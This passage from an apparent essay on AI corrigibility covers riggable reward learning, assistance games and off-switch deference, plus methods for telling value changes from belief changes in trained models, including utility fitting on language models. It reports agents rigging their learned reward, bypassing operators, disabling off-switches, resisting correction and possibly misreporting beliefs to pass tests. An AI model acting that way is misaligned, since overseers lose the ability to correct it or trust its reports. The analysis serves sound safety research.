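V = Σ P(h | policy) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

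The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent's actions affect this value by changing what happens, and they can also affect it by changing which reward function is used to evaluate what happens.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the probabilities come from learning about an environment μ that already determines how probable each reward function is:

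P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions may then change how much it learns, but not the truth it is learning about. The Bayesian agent's learning process is uninfluenceable, and the second agent's is riggable.

A process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what one parent says, and who chooses which parent to ask. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother would settle on "banker" with certainty, and asking the father would settle on "doctor". No fixed fact about the right career fits both results, so the process is influenceable.

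Unriggable processes can still have very bad results. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because white and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side the agent is rewarded for. The agent reverses the reward because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

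Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a grid of twelve squares. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. They compared an agent that adopts the first answer it receives with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one the mother would name if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

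| What the agent knows at the start | What the adopting agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

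In the first row, the adopting agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the answer counts only once she has given it. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with the reward function that gives less reward.

A designer can repair any such process by building a counterfactual agent. Suppose she tells an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. If she instead tells it to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. But the agent then has to work out what would have happened, and the designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely.

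The repair also conflicts with another aim of AI safety, which is to let developers correct a system's values as they discover mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so people must settle a great deal in advance to make it uninfluenceable. Developers would have to give up some of their freedom to make corrections or accept some risk of manipulation.

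### Assistance games

Assistance games, in which a robot serves a human's utility function while learning what that function is, are meant to combine learning with correction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that the original version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats human behaviour as evidence of what the human values. The robot's learning is uninfluenceable if the human's preferences are fixed before the game begins. Neth points out that they might not be fixed, since a robot's proposal could change what a person wants. A robot that judged itself by the person's later preferences could then gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

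Another objection is that the human may have no utility function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. Assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Benavoli and colleagues reach a related result about training data. People who have to choose between two answers they cannot compare may choose differently each time, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will take them for irrational, which weakens its reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the human's preferences be incomplete. They also prove that when people are only boundedly rational, a robot will stay under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about people's utilities, rather than using a single best estimate.

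Even with well-defined preferences, the robot may misread them. The overnight agent would tolerate an error rate of about 12% from the operator before bypassing her, but the limit can be much lower. Neth adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because 10% of the time she declines a booking she would have disliked. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, the value of asking is

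40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer errors it will tolerate before it stops deferring.

Neth also distinguishes deferring, where the robot must do what Alice says, from learning, where it listens to her but can still choose. At an error rate of 2%, listening is worth 40, slightly more than deferring, but only because the robot would book the hotel whatever she said. Whether it defers therefore depends on its prior, its initial credences about her preferences. Designers turned to assistance games because specifying the right reward function is hard, and Neth thinks specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

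Some agents may not want more information. The theorem that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by conditioning. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. Neth argues that an agent that allows for errors in its own updating will sometimes do best to refuse free information.

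An example from Garber and colleagues shows how private information can lead a robot to bypass even a rational human. An assistant writes code to delete a user's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
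| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the user serves her interests here because she can't see which code she is approving.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews other ways deference can fail. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off-switch first, then learn what it needs and decide. Ryan Carey had earlier pointed out that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values can resist correction even within an assistance game.

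These objections concern guarantees, and assistance games may still be useful for training helpful systems. For years they were too hard to solve at any realistic size. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero (also 2025) as the first scalable approach, and reports that AssistanceZero helped effectively in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that a system can assist someone while uncertain about her goal, but it does not show that the system would let her switch it off.

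Some recent designs build deference into the agent's values instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses five utility functions in a strict order of priority, including one for deference and one for keeping the off-switch accessible, and claims provable guarantees for the resulting design. Benavoli and colleagues likewise rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every other task, so that no gain on a task can outweigh it. With that ranking, the overnight agent would stop when asked, whatever its credence that the backup power works. It would also stop on nights when the power works and the operator is mistaken, losing 8 each time.

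## Telling a change of values from a change of beliefs

A developer retrains the overnight agent, and it now accepts the job it used to decline. Before training, the value it assigned to running the job was 1 lower than the value it assigned to leaving the job alone. Now it is 6.2 higher. Training may have made the agent more confident in the backup power, or it may have changed the value the agent assigns to losing power in the middle of a job. The developer needs to know which, because a more confident agent will still decline the job when it receives a report that the backup has failed, while an agent that no longer counts losing power as bad will run it anyway.

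### Two explanations of one preference

Each explanation accounts for the new preference exactly:

| | Before training | Belief changed | Utility changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in A (backup works) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Utility of "job runs, backup fails" | −10 | −10 | 4.4 |
| Value of running the job | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Value of leaving it alone | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Advantage of running it | −1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

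Mixtures of the two also fit. Let q be the agent's new credence in A and s its new utility for "job runs, backup fails". If the other three utilities have stayed the same, then

8q + s(1 − q) = 6.2

A credence of 0.7 with a utility of 2 satisfies this equation, and so does a credence of 0.775 with a utility of 0. Watching the agent accept the job on a hundred more nights wouldn't help, because each night gives the developer the same equation in two unknowns. She needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the credence in A.

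### The conditional-preference test

She can get one by finding out what the agent prefers on the supposition that the backup fails and comparing that with what it preferred before training.

| Supposing the backup fails | Running the job | Leaving it alone | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | 0 | Leave it |
| After, if the belief changed | −10 | 0 | Leave it |
| After, if the utility changed | 4.4 | 0 | Run it |

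When an agent supposes that the power fails, it still refuses the job if only its beliefs have changed, but runs it if it has the new utility. The developer should also repeat the comparison on the supposition that the backup works, since training could have changed the utilities for that case instead.

If she can measure the strength of the conditional preference, she can also separate the mixtures. This strength is s, the amount by which the agent prefers running the job to leaving it, supposing the power fails. The equation above then gives q. If s is 2, the credence has risen to 0.7 and the utility has risen as well. Units of utility are arbitrary, so she has to measure s against something that she trusts to have stayed the same, such as the 8 by which the agent prefers to run the job when the power works.

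Under one of Bradley's axioms for conditional preference, an agent prefers X to Y supposing A exactly when it prefers "X and A" to "Y and A". The developer can therefore ask for an ordinary preference between "the job runs and the backup fails" and "no job and the backup fails", which doesn't require the agent to be good at supposing things.

The test checks whether the agent's conditional preferences are rigid, so the developer can use Bradley's theorem about generalised conditioning to interpret the result. If the agent passes, a shift of credence between A and not-A could be part of the explanation, and if it fails, something else has changed too.

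An agent can pass the test even though its utilities have changed, if the change adds the same amount to every outcome in a cell. The earlier agent that added 3 to the utility of both outcomes where the backup works would pass. Comparing outcomes across cells would reveal the change. At first, the agent is indifferent between "no job, backup works" for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of "job runs, backup works" and otherwise "no job, backup fails", because 0.2 × 10 = 2. After the change, it is indifferent only if that chance is 5/13, or about 38%. This check works only if the agent believes the stated chances.

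### False alarms

The test can also fail when the agent's values have stayed the same. One cause is a partition too coarse to show everything the agent has learned. Suppose that when the power fails during a job, the job either resumes later, with a utility of 6, or is lost, with a utility of −14. If the agent originally thinks there is a 20% chance that it will resume, running the job when the backup fails is worth

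0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−14) = −10

The −10 in the table was then an average, not the utility of a complete outcome. Training on recent records teaches the agent that new software saves the job's progress, and its credence that an interrupted job will resume rises to 0.92. The average is now 0.92 × 6 + 0.08 × (−14) = 4.4. Supposing that the backup fails, the agent now runs the job it used to refuse, exactly as if its utility had changed.

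Bradley acknowledges this gap in his argument for rigidity. He also points out that people often don't know everything they have learned, and that they find this out only when rigidity fails. An alarm therefore gives the developer a reason to look for something her description left out. If she divides the failure cell in two, she finds that the agent has always preferred to run a job that would resume and to refuse a job that would be lost. Training left both conditional preferences unchanged, so the change came from the agent's beliefs.

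The developer can't be sure that she has divided the cells finely enough. Someone who wants to argue that the agent's values haven't changed can always propose another hidden fact, and she then has to judge whether the agent could have learned it from the training data. If two outcomes are complete, a change in beliefs can't explain a change in the agent's conditional preference between them, but the developer can't tell from the preference itself whether the outcomes are complete.

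False alarms can also occur when the agent does not take a supposition seriously. If the developer says "the backup has failed" and the agent suspects a test, it may treat her words as weak evidence. Suppose it thinks she is five times as likely to say this when the backup has failed as when it hasn't. Before training, her words lower its credence in A from 0.5 to 1/6, and it refuses the job. After a change of belief alone, they lower its credence from 0.9 to 9/14, or about 0.64, which is still above the threshold of 0.56. The agent therefore runs the job and seems to have acquired a new utility. The developer can catch the mistake by offering a bet that pays only if the backup works, because an agent that was really supposing failure would pay nothing for it.

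An agent that is nearly certain of A may also treat the supposition as contrary to fact. When the developer asks what it would prefer if the backup had failed, the agent may imagine a night when the operator knew about the failure and called a technician. Its answer then depends on its beliefs about technicians, which the developer did not mean to test.

A further difficulty arises if training moves the credence in A to 1, because the agent then has no ordinary conditional credences given failure. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, discusses the same problem for a person who is sure which act she will perform. On Jeffrey's account, she can say that her act is best, but she can't rank the acts she has ruled out. Joyce recommends a Rényi–Popper measure, which takes conditional probability as basic and so allows credences given a proposition with probability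 zero. To test an agent that may become certain of things, a designer has to build in conditional attitudes of this kind.

### Bolker's transformation

So far, the developer has known the agent's credences and utilities before training. If her only evidence for them is the agent's preferences among propositions, she may be unable to determine either one. The transformation from *The Logic of Decision* that turned a credence of 0.5 into 0.61 is one of a family. *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966) supplied the mathematics behind it.

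That transformation multiplied each outcome's credence by 1 + 0.04v and divided its re-zeroed value v by the same factor. Other members of the family replace 0.04 with a different multiplier c. With c = 0.05, the overnight example becomes:

| Outcome | Old credence | Old value | Factor | New credence | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job runs, backup works | 0.25 | 9.5 | 1.475 | 0.369 | 6.44 |
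| Job runs, backup fails | 0.25 | −10.5 | 0.475 | 0.119 | −22.11 |
| No job, backup works | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.075 | 0.269 | 1.40 |
| No job, backup fails | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.975 | 0.244 | −0.51 |

The new credences still add up to 1, but the credence in A is now 0.6375 instead of 0.5. Every preference stays as it was. The product of credence and value is the same for each outcome as before, so for any proposition Q,

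new Cr(Q) = Cr(Q) × (1 + c × Des(Q))

new Des(Q) = Des(Q) / (1 + c × Des(Q))

As long as the factor is positive, a higher old desirability always gives a higher new one, so the ranking of propositions can't change. In the example, the factors stay positive for any c between about −0.105 and 0.095. The same preferences therefore fit any credence in A between 0.21 and 0.76.

Four outcomes can only illustrate the result. With just 15 propositions to rank, many other sets of numbers fit the ranking too. Bolker's theorem concerns much richer sets, in which every proposition divides into more specific ones without end. In Bradley's statement of it, any two descriptions of the same preferences are then related by

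v′ = (av + b) / (cv + d)

where ad − bc is positive and the new credences are positive and add up to 1. The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 1. Setting c to zero leaves only the familiar freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility.

Preferences still determine the ratio between the credences of two equally desirable propositions, because the transformation multiplies both credences by the same factor. For example, "the job runs" and "no job, backup fails" both have a value of −0.5, and the first is twice as probable as the second before and after the transformation. The theory relies on an axiom called impartiality for such comparisons. To compare two equally good, incompatible propositions, we combine each with a third proposition that is better or worse than they are and incompatible with both. If the two combinations are equally good, the original propositions are equally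 probable. Under the axiom, the result must be the same whichever third proposition we choose. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision Symposium in honor of Richard Jeffrey*, called this axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

Steele and Stefánsson (2025) observe in *Notes to Decision Theory* that when propositions differ in desirability, an agent's preferences may not even determine which one it considers more probable. The overnight agent's choices fit both c = 0.05 and c = −0.05. With c = 0.05, its credence in A is 0.6375, so it considers working power more probable than failure. With c = −0.05, its credence in A is 0.3625, so it considers failure more probable.

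### Demski's geometric account

Demski draws the transformation on a graph, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's credence, and its height is credence multiplied by desirability. The arrow for A ends at (0.5, 2.75), and the arrow for not-A ends at (0.5, −2.75).

If two propositions are incompatible, we get the arrow for "one or the other" by placing their arrows end to end. The arrows for A and not-A add up to (1, 0), the arrow for the certain proposition. A proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow, so an agent prefers propositions whose arrows point more steeply upwards. Jeffrey's averaging rule becomes the fact that the sum of two incompatible propositions' arrows points between them.

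Preferences depend only on the order of the arrows' directions. We can stretch or tilt the whole picture without changing that order, provided we don't flip it. Stretching it vertically changes the unit of utility, and sliding each arrow's tip up or down in proportion to its credence moves utility's zero. Bolker's transformation slides the tips sideways in proportion to their height. With c = 0.05, the arrow for A moves from (0.5, 2.75) to (0.6375, 2.75), and the arrow for not-A moves from (0.5, −2.75) to (0.3625, −2.75).

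Credences can't be negative, so every arrow must stay to the right of the vertical axis. If none of the arrows is close to that axis, the picture can be tilted somewhat without any arrow crossing it, so more than one direction could represent probability.

Demski concludes that probability and utility are closely linked and mean little in isolation. On this view, a credence partly measures how much the agent cares about what happens in a possibility. The geometry supports the weaker claim that preferences alone may not separate probability from utility. The agent may still have other states that separate them, such as a stored probability that its other reasoning uses.

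### Why more evidence does not help

If an agent updates by conditioning, the two descriptions agree about its preferences whatever it learns. After it learns E, it ranks propositions the way it used to rank their conjunctions with E, and the two descriptions already agreed about those conjunctions. Under both descriptions, the agent runs the job if it learns that the backup works and refuses it if it learns that the backup has failed.

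The two descriptions also give the same preferences when the evidence is uncertain. If a message multiplies the odds of working power by nine, the credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 under the original description and from 0.6375 to about 0.94 under the transformed one. The message changes the relative weights of the outcomes in the same way under both, so the factors of 1 + 0.05v still relate the two sets of numbers and every preference still matches. An observer therefore could not tell the descriptions apart by watching how the agent's choices change in response to evidence.

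A developer therefore cannot detect some changes from preferences. If training moved the agent from the table's old credences and values to the new ones, its beliefs and utilities would both change, but it would make every choice as before. Passing the test shows only that a belief-driven explanation is available, and other descriptions of the same preferences may include a utility change.

A reversal between complete outcomes is more secure evidence of a change of values, because Bolker's transformation never changes the order of two propositions. If the agent used to rank "job runs, backup fails" below "no job, backup fails" and now ranks it above, then its outcome utilities have changed under every description that fits its preferences. The developer can conclude this without knowing the right value of c, though she still has to rule out the false alarms.

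### What restores uniqueness

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that utilities are unbounded both above and below. If some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, any nonzero multiplier c makes the factor 1 + cv negative somewhere, so the credences are unique. In the geometric picture, some arrows lie arbitrarily close to the vertical axis at both ends, which leaves no room to tilt. Utilities must be unbounded in both directions because a positive c is compatible with unlimited good and a negative c with unlimited harm. Bradley makes this assumption to avoid needless complication. The assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but a developer who has capped a system's reward has no reason to think it true of her system.

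She could instead find independent evidence about credences. Joyce's representation theorem starts from two rankings of propositions, one by the agent's preferences and one by how likely the agent thinks they are. If the rankings satisfy suitable axioms, they determine the agent's probabilities uniquely and its utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. He considers this an improvement on theories that derive everything from preference. He thinks reducing the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire makes belief depend on practical concerns in an unacceptable way and requires implausibly strong assumptions about what people can compare.

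In the overnight example, one likelihood judgement is enough to determine c. The transformation makes the credence in A equal to 0.5 + 2.75c, so if the agent considers A as likely as not-A, c must be zero. The judgement has to concern a proposition whose truth matters to the agent. If a coin toss has nothing to do with the job or the power, "the coin lands heads" has a re-zeroed desirability of zero and gets the same credence in every description, so asking about the coin would reveal nothing about c. Knowing that the agent treats the job and the power as independent would also determine c.

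Whether likelihood judgements count as independent evidence depends on what preferences are. If preferences are judgements of value, an agent that can make them can presumably judge likelihood too. Someone who equates preference with choice will treat a stated probability as one more piece of behaviour to explain. A developer working with a real model also has to find out whether the model's stated probabilities guide its choices.

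### Utilities that vary with the state

Savage's theory yields a unique probability, and so seems to avoid the problem, only because it assumes that a consequence is equally valuable in every state of the world. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) examines what happens without that assumption. If the credence in a state changes from p to q, we can multiply the utility of every consequence in that state by p/q. The product of credence and utility stays the same, so every act keeps its expected utility.

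For the overnight job, we can raise the credence in A to 0.9 if we also rescale the utilities:

| | Backup works | Backup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Job runs | 5.56 | −50 |
| No job | 1.11 | 0 |

Running the job is still worth 0 and leaving it alone is still worth 1. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 would work, which is a wider range than Bolker's transformation allows.

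Schervish and colleagues illustrate the problem with currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning one in the second. If a dollar is equally valuable to her in both cases, she thinks them equally probable. But 100 yen is worth a dollar in the first case and two-thirds of a dollar in the second. If we assume instead that a yen is equally valuable to her in both, the same preferences imply a credence of 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. We can't determine from her choices which currency has the constant value.

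A defender of Savage can reply that we should describe consequences more fully, in terms of what the money will buy, until their value no longer depends on the state. That is good advice, but we can't tell from the agent's choices whether we have succeeded. It is also hard to apply to the overnight example, because the agent cares about the backup power itself, so the state is part of what it values.

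A better reply is to use more of the agent's preferences. Savage's agent ranks acts, while Jeffrey's also ranks propositions such as A, and that ranking can show that a table has been rescaled. The original agent values working power at 6 and "the job runs if and only if the backup works" at 5. The rescaled numbers reverse this order, because they put working power at 3.33 and leave the other proposition at 5. An observer who knows how the agent ranks these two propositions can therefore reject the rescaled numbers.

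Bolker's transformation remains. Bradley removes it in his unified theory by letting agents have preferences about conditional prospects, such as "if the backup works, the job runs". The value of this prospect is the agent's credence that the backup works multiplied by what the job adds when the backup works. For the original agent, it is 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1.5 for "no job, backup works". With the transformed numbers, it is 0.6375 × (6.44 − 4.31), or about 1.36, less than the 1.40 for the same alternative. The conditional prospect therefore ranks differently under the two descriptions, even though they agree about every ordinary proposition.

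Bradley proves that preferences over conditional prospects can determine credences uniquely without assuming that consequences have the same value in every state. His method uses neutral propositions, such as the result of a coin toss that makes no difference to how the agent values anything else. The proof also assumes that some circumstance can always offset the difference in value between two prospects, a condition Bradley admits is far from weak. Joyce had already objected to a similar assumption in one of Peter Fishburn's theories, arguing that no act could make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Bradley thinks the condition only makes the proof easier and doesn't distort the result. He also says that choices reflect attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly, so his solution helps most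 when an observer can access the agent's judgements.

### When the agent may be irrational

All these methods assume that the agent chooses what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns rewards into actions. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Before training, for example, the overnight agent left the job alone, and at least three pairs explain this:

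- The agent maximises expected utility with the utilities 10, −10, 2 and 0.
- The agent minimises expected utility with the utilities −10, 10, −2 and 0. Running the job is worth 0 and leaving it alone is worth −1, so it picks the lower value.
- The agent has no preferences and follows a rule to leave such jobs alone.

Observing the agent in more situations does not help, because each explanation can reproduce all of the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the true one either. A program that reproduces the behaviour needs only a little extra code to describe the agent as perfectly rational and rewarded for doing exactly what it does. An accurate account of a person's values and biases is likely to be more complicated. They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions that observations alone cannot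 supply, such as which behaviour counts as a mistake.

People constantly make such assumptions about one another, often successfully. A developer also has evidence besides behaviour, since she knows what the training rewarded and can inspect the program. And the result is less of a problem for comparing the agent's values over time than for describing them fully. Suppose the developer assumes only that training did not change the planner, and that the agent used to refuse the job on the supposition that the power fails but now runs it on the same supposition. The utility of "job runs, backup fails" then rises from −10 to 4.4 under the maximising description and falls from 10 to −4.4 under the minimising one. The descriptions differ on what the agent wants, but under both of them the reversal is a change of utility.

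Training could also change the planner. The agent might have stopped weighing outcomes and learned to accept every job, and would then also fail the conditional-preference test. To check for this, the developer can attach a penalty of 5 to running the job. This would lower the utility of running the job when the backup fails from 4.4 to −0.6, so an agent that still weighs outcomes would refuse it, while one that accepts every job would run it.

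## Measuring the change in a trained model

The developer of the overnight agent knew its utilities before training because she had written them down. Nobody does this for a language model, so its developer has to estimate its utilities and credences from its answers, which vary from one run to the next. The model's developer can still look for a change of values by comparing two checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

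### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose a language model now decides whether to run the overnight job, and the developer has one checkpoint from before the retraining and one from after it. She can compare them as follows:

1. Ask the earlier checkpoint for its credences on their own. For example, ask how probable it is that the backup power will work tonight, in a conversation that doesn't mention the job.
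2. Ask it to choose between fully described outcomes, such as "the job runs and the backup works" and "no job runs and the backup works". Repeat each question many times in both orders, then fit a utility to each outcome.
3. Check the fitted utilities on gambles with stated odds.
4. Ask the later checkpoint the same questions in the same way.
5. Predict the later checkpoint's decisions about the job from the old utilities and the new credences.
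6. Compare the predictions with its actual decisions. If they differ by more than repeated runs of one checkpoint do, treat the remaining difference as evidence of a utility change.

Asking for credences separately matters because an agent's preferences alone may not determine them.

### Fitting utilities to noisy choices

If a model prefers one outcome in seven runs out of ten, no fixed pair of utilities explains the other three runs. Random-utility models solve this by letting each outcome's utility vary from run to run. In the version that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome x follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each run, the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility. If the two utilities vary independently, the probability that it chooses x over y is

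P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns the gap between the means into a probability, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. A fitting program searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and each outcome's mean serves as its utility.

For the overnight job, suppose the means are the four original utilities and every variance is 8, so the square root is 4:

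| Comparison | Gap in utility | How often the model chooses the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "No job, backup works" against "no job, backup fails" | 2 | 69% |
| "Job runs, backup works" against "no job, backup works" | 8 | 98% |
| "No job, backup fails" against "job runs, backup fails" | 10 | 99.4% |

Large gaps are hard to measure this way. If the last gap grew from 10 to 12, the model would choose the better outcome 99.9% of the time, and the developer would need thousands of answers to notice the change. Gambles help because she can adjust the odds until the model is nearly indifferent, where its choices are most informative.

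The formula also doesn't fix the unit of utility, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation gives the same choice probabilities. If training only made the model's choices more consistent, a fit that kept the old variances would make all its values look stronger. Here too the developer needs a reference she trusts to have stayed the same. She can give two outcomes the same utilities at both checkpoints, such as 10 for "job runs, backup works" and 0 for "no job, backup fails", and look for changes in the other utilities.

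A fit can also rank the outcomes correctly but space their utilities incorrectly. If "no job, backup works" has a utility of 2, the model should be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst, as before. If the model is instead indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 0.7, the utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. Expected utility depends on the spacing that gambles reveal, so the developer should use 4 in her predictions if the model accepts the stated odds.

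### A worked prediction

Suppose the earlier checkpoint has a credence of 0.5 in working power and the later one has a credence of 0.7. With the original utilities, the advantage of running the job is 18q − 10, where q is the credence. If the two options also have a variance of 8 each, the results might look like this:

| | Credence in A | Advantage of running the job | How often it accepts the job |
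|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.5 | −1 | 40% |
| Prediction for the later checkpoint | 0.7 | 2.6 | 74% |
| Later checkpoint, observed | 0.7 | 6.2 | 94% |

The change in credence explains a rise from 40% to 74%. The other 20 percentage points correspond to 3.6 units of utility. One possible cause is that the utility of "job runs, backup fails" has risen from −10 to 2. The model gives this outcome a probability of 0.3 if it runs the job, so a rise of 12 adds 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 to the expected utility of running it.

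The developer can test whether this is the cause by looking at the model's choices between complete outcomes. If the utility has risen to 2, the later checkpoint will choose "job runs, backup fails" over "no job, backup fails" 69% of the time, instead of less than 1%. If it still almost never does, she should suspect the credence instead. A model that reports a credence of 0.7 but acts on one of 0.9 would also accept the job 94% of the time, even if its utility hadn't changed.

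### The evidence from *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to fit utilities to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to say which "implied state of the world" they would prefer by replying "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, and they fitted a Thurstone model to the answers.

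The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear predictors on the models' internal activations. In larger models, these predictors predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, which suggests that the models represent something like the utilities internally.

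The researchers then compared the utility a model assigned to a gamble with the average utility of its possible results. The difference was smaller in larger models, both for stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates. This second kind of gamble is closer to the overnight job, where nobody tells the model the odds.

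To save questions, Mazeika and colleagues asked mostly about pairs of outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons. Such adaptive questioning can go wrong if preferences change during the questioning. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people choosing between moral options. When a simulated person's preferences changed drastically and the options had many features, adaptive questioning did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on the old answers. A developer should therefore fit the later checkpoint's utilities from scratch, using the same pairs for both checkpoints.

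### What the descriptions leave out

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* was its estimate of "exchange rates" between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of people and concluded that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Critics replied that the prompt measures which piece of news the model would rather hear, not whom it would save. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria also implies that someone there caught it, which is rare and might mean an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria implies little beyond the recovery. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both lives equally.

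One critic reran the experiment with prompts that also said what would happen to the other group. The ratio for GPT-4o fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the team meant the options as news relative to an assumed background, and that stating both outcomes describes different states of the world. He also said that letting models reason before they answer brings the ratios much closer to one. A developer should therefore give both checkpoints the same amount of reasoning, or she may mistake a difference in reasoning for a change of values.

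The same gap affects many ordinary descriptions. One of the 500 outcomes was the United States introducing a national carbon tax. Suppose a model likes the tax only because it might cut emissions. If training on economic research makes the model more confident that the tax would cut emissions, the tax's fitted utility will rise, even though the model values lower emissions as much as before.

The developer can reduce this problem by writing the consequences into each option. For the overnight job, she should say whether an interrupted job resumes or is lost, what happens to the equipment and whether the operator needs the results. She can also ask each checkpoint what it expects to follow from an outcome. If the two checkpoints give different answers, their utilities for that outcome could still depend on their beliefs, and she should divide it into more specific outcomes before comparing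 utilities.

### Whether stated probabilities guide choices

A model's stated probability is useful only if the model acts on something close to it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this by giving four model configurations medical cases concerning heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Their only assumption about the model's utilities was that they depend solely on the action and the patient's true condition.

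If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then the model's decision should not help an observer who already has that probability predict the condition. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision did help. Adding it to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for two settings of GPT-5. The models therefore acted on some information that their stated probabilities left out, although the amount was small for the stronger models.

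Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, and the results for the other six were inconclusive. Passing both tests shows only that a nearly rational agent holding the stated belief could have made the same choices. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

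More recent models seem to do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They tested whether they could predict a model's answers from a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

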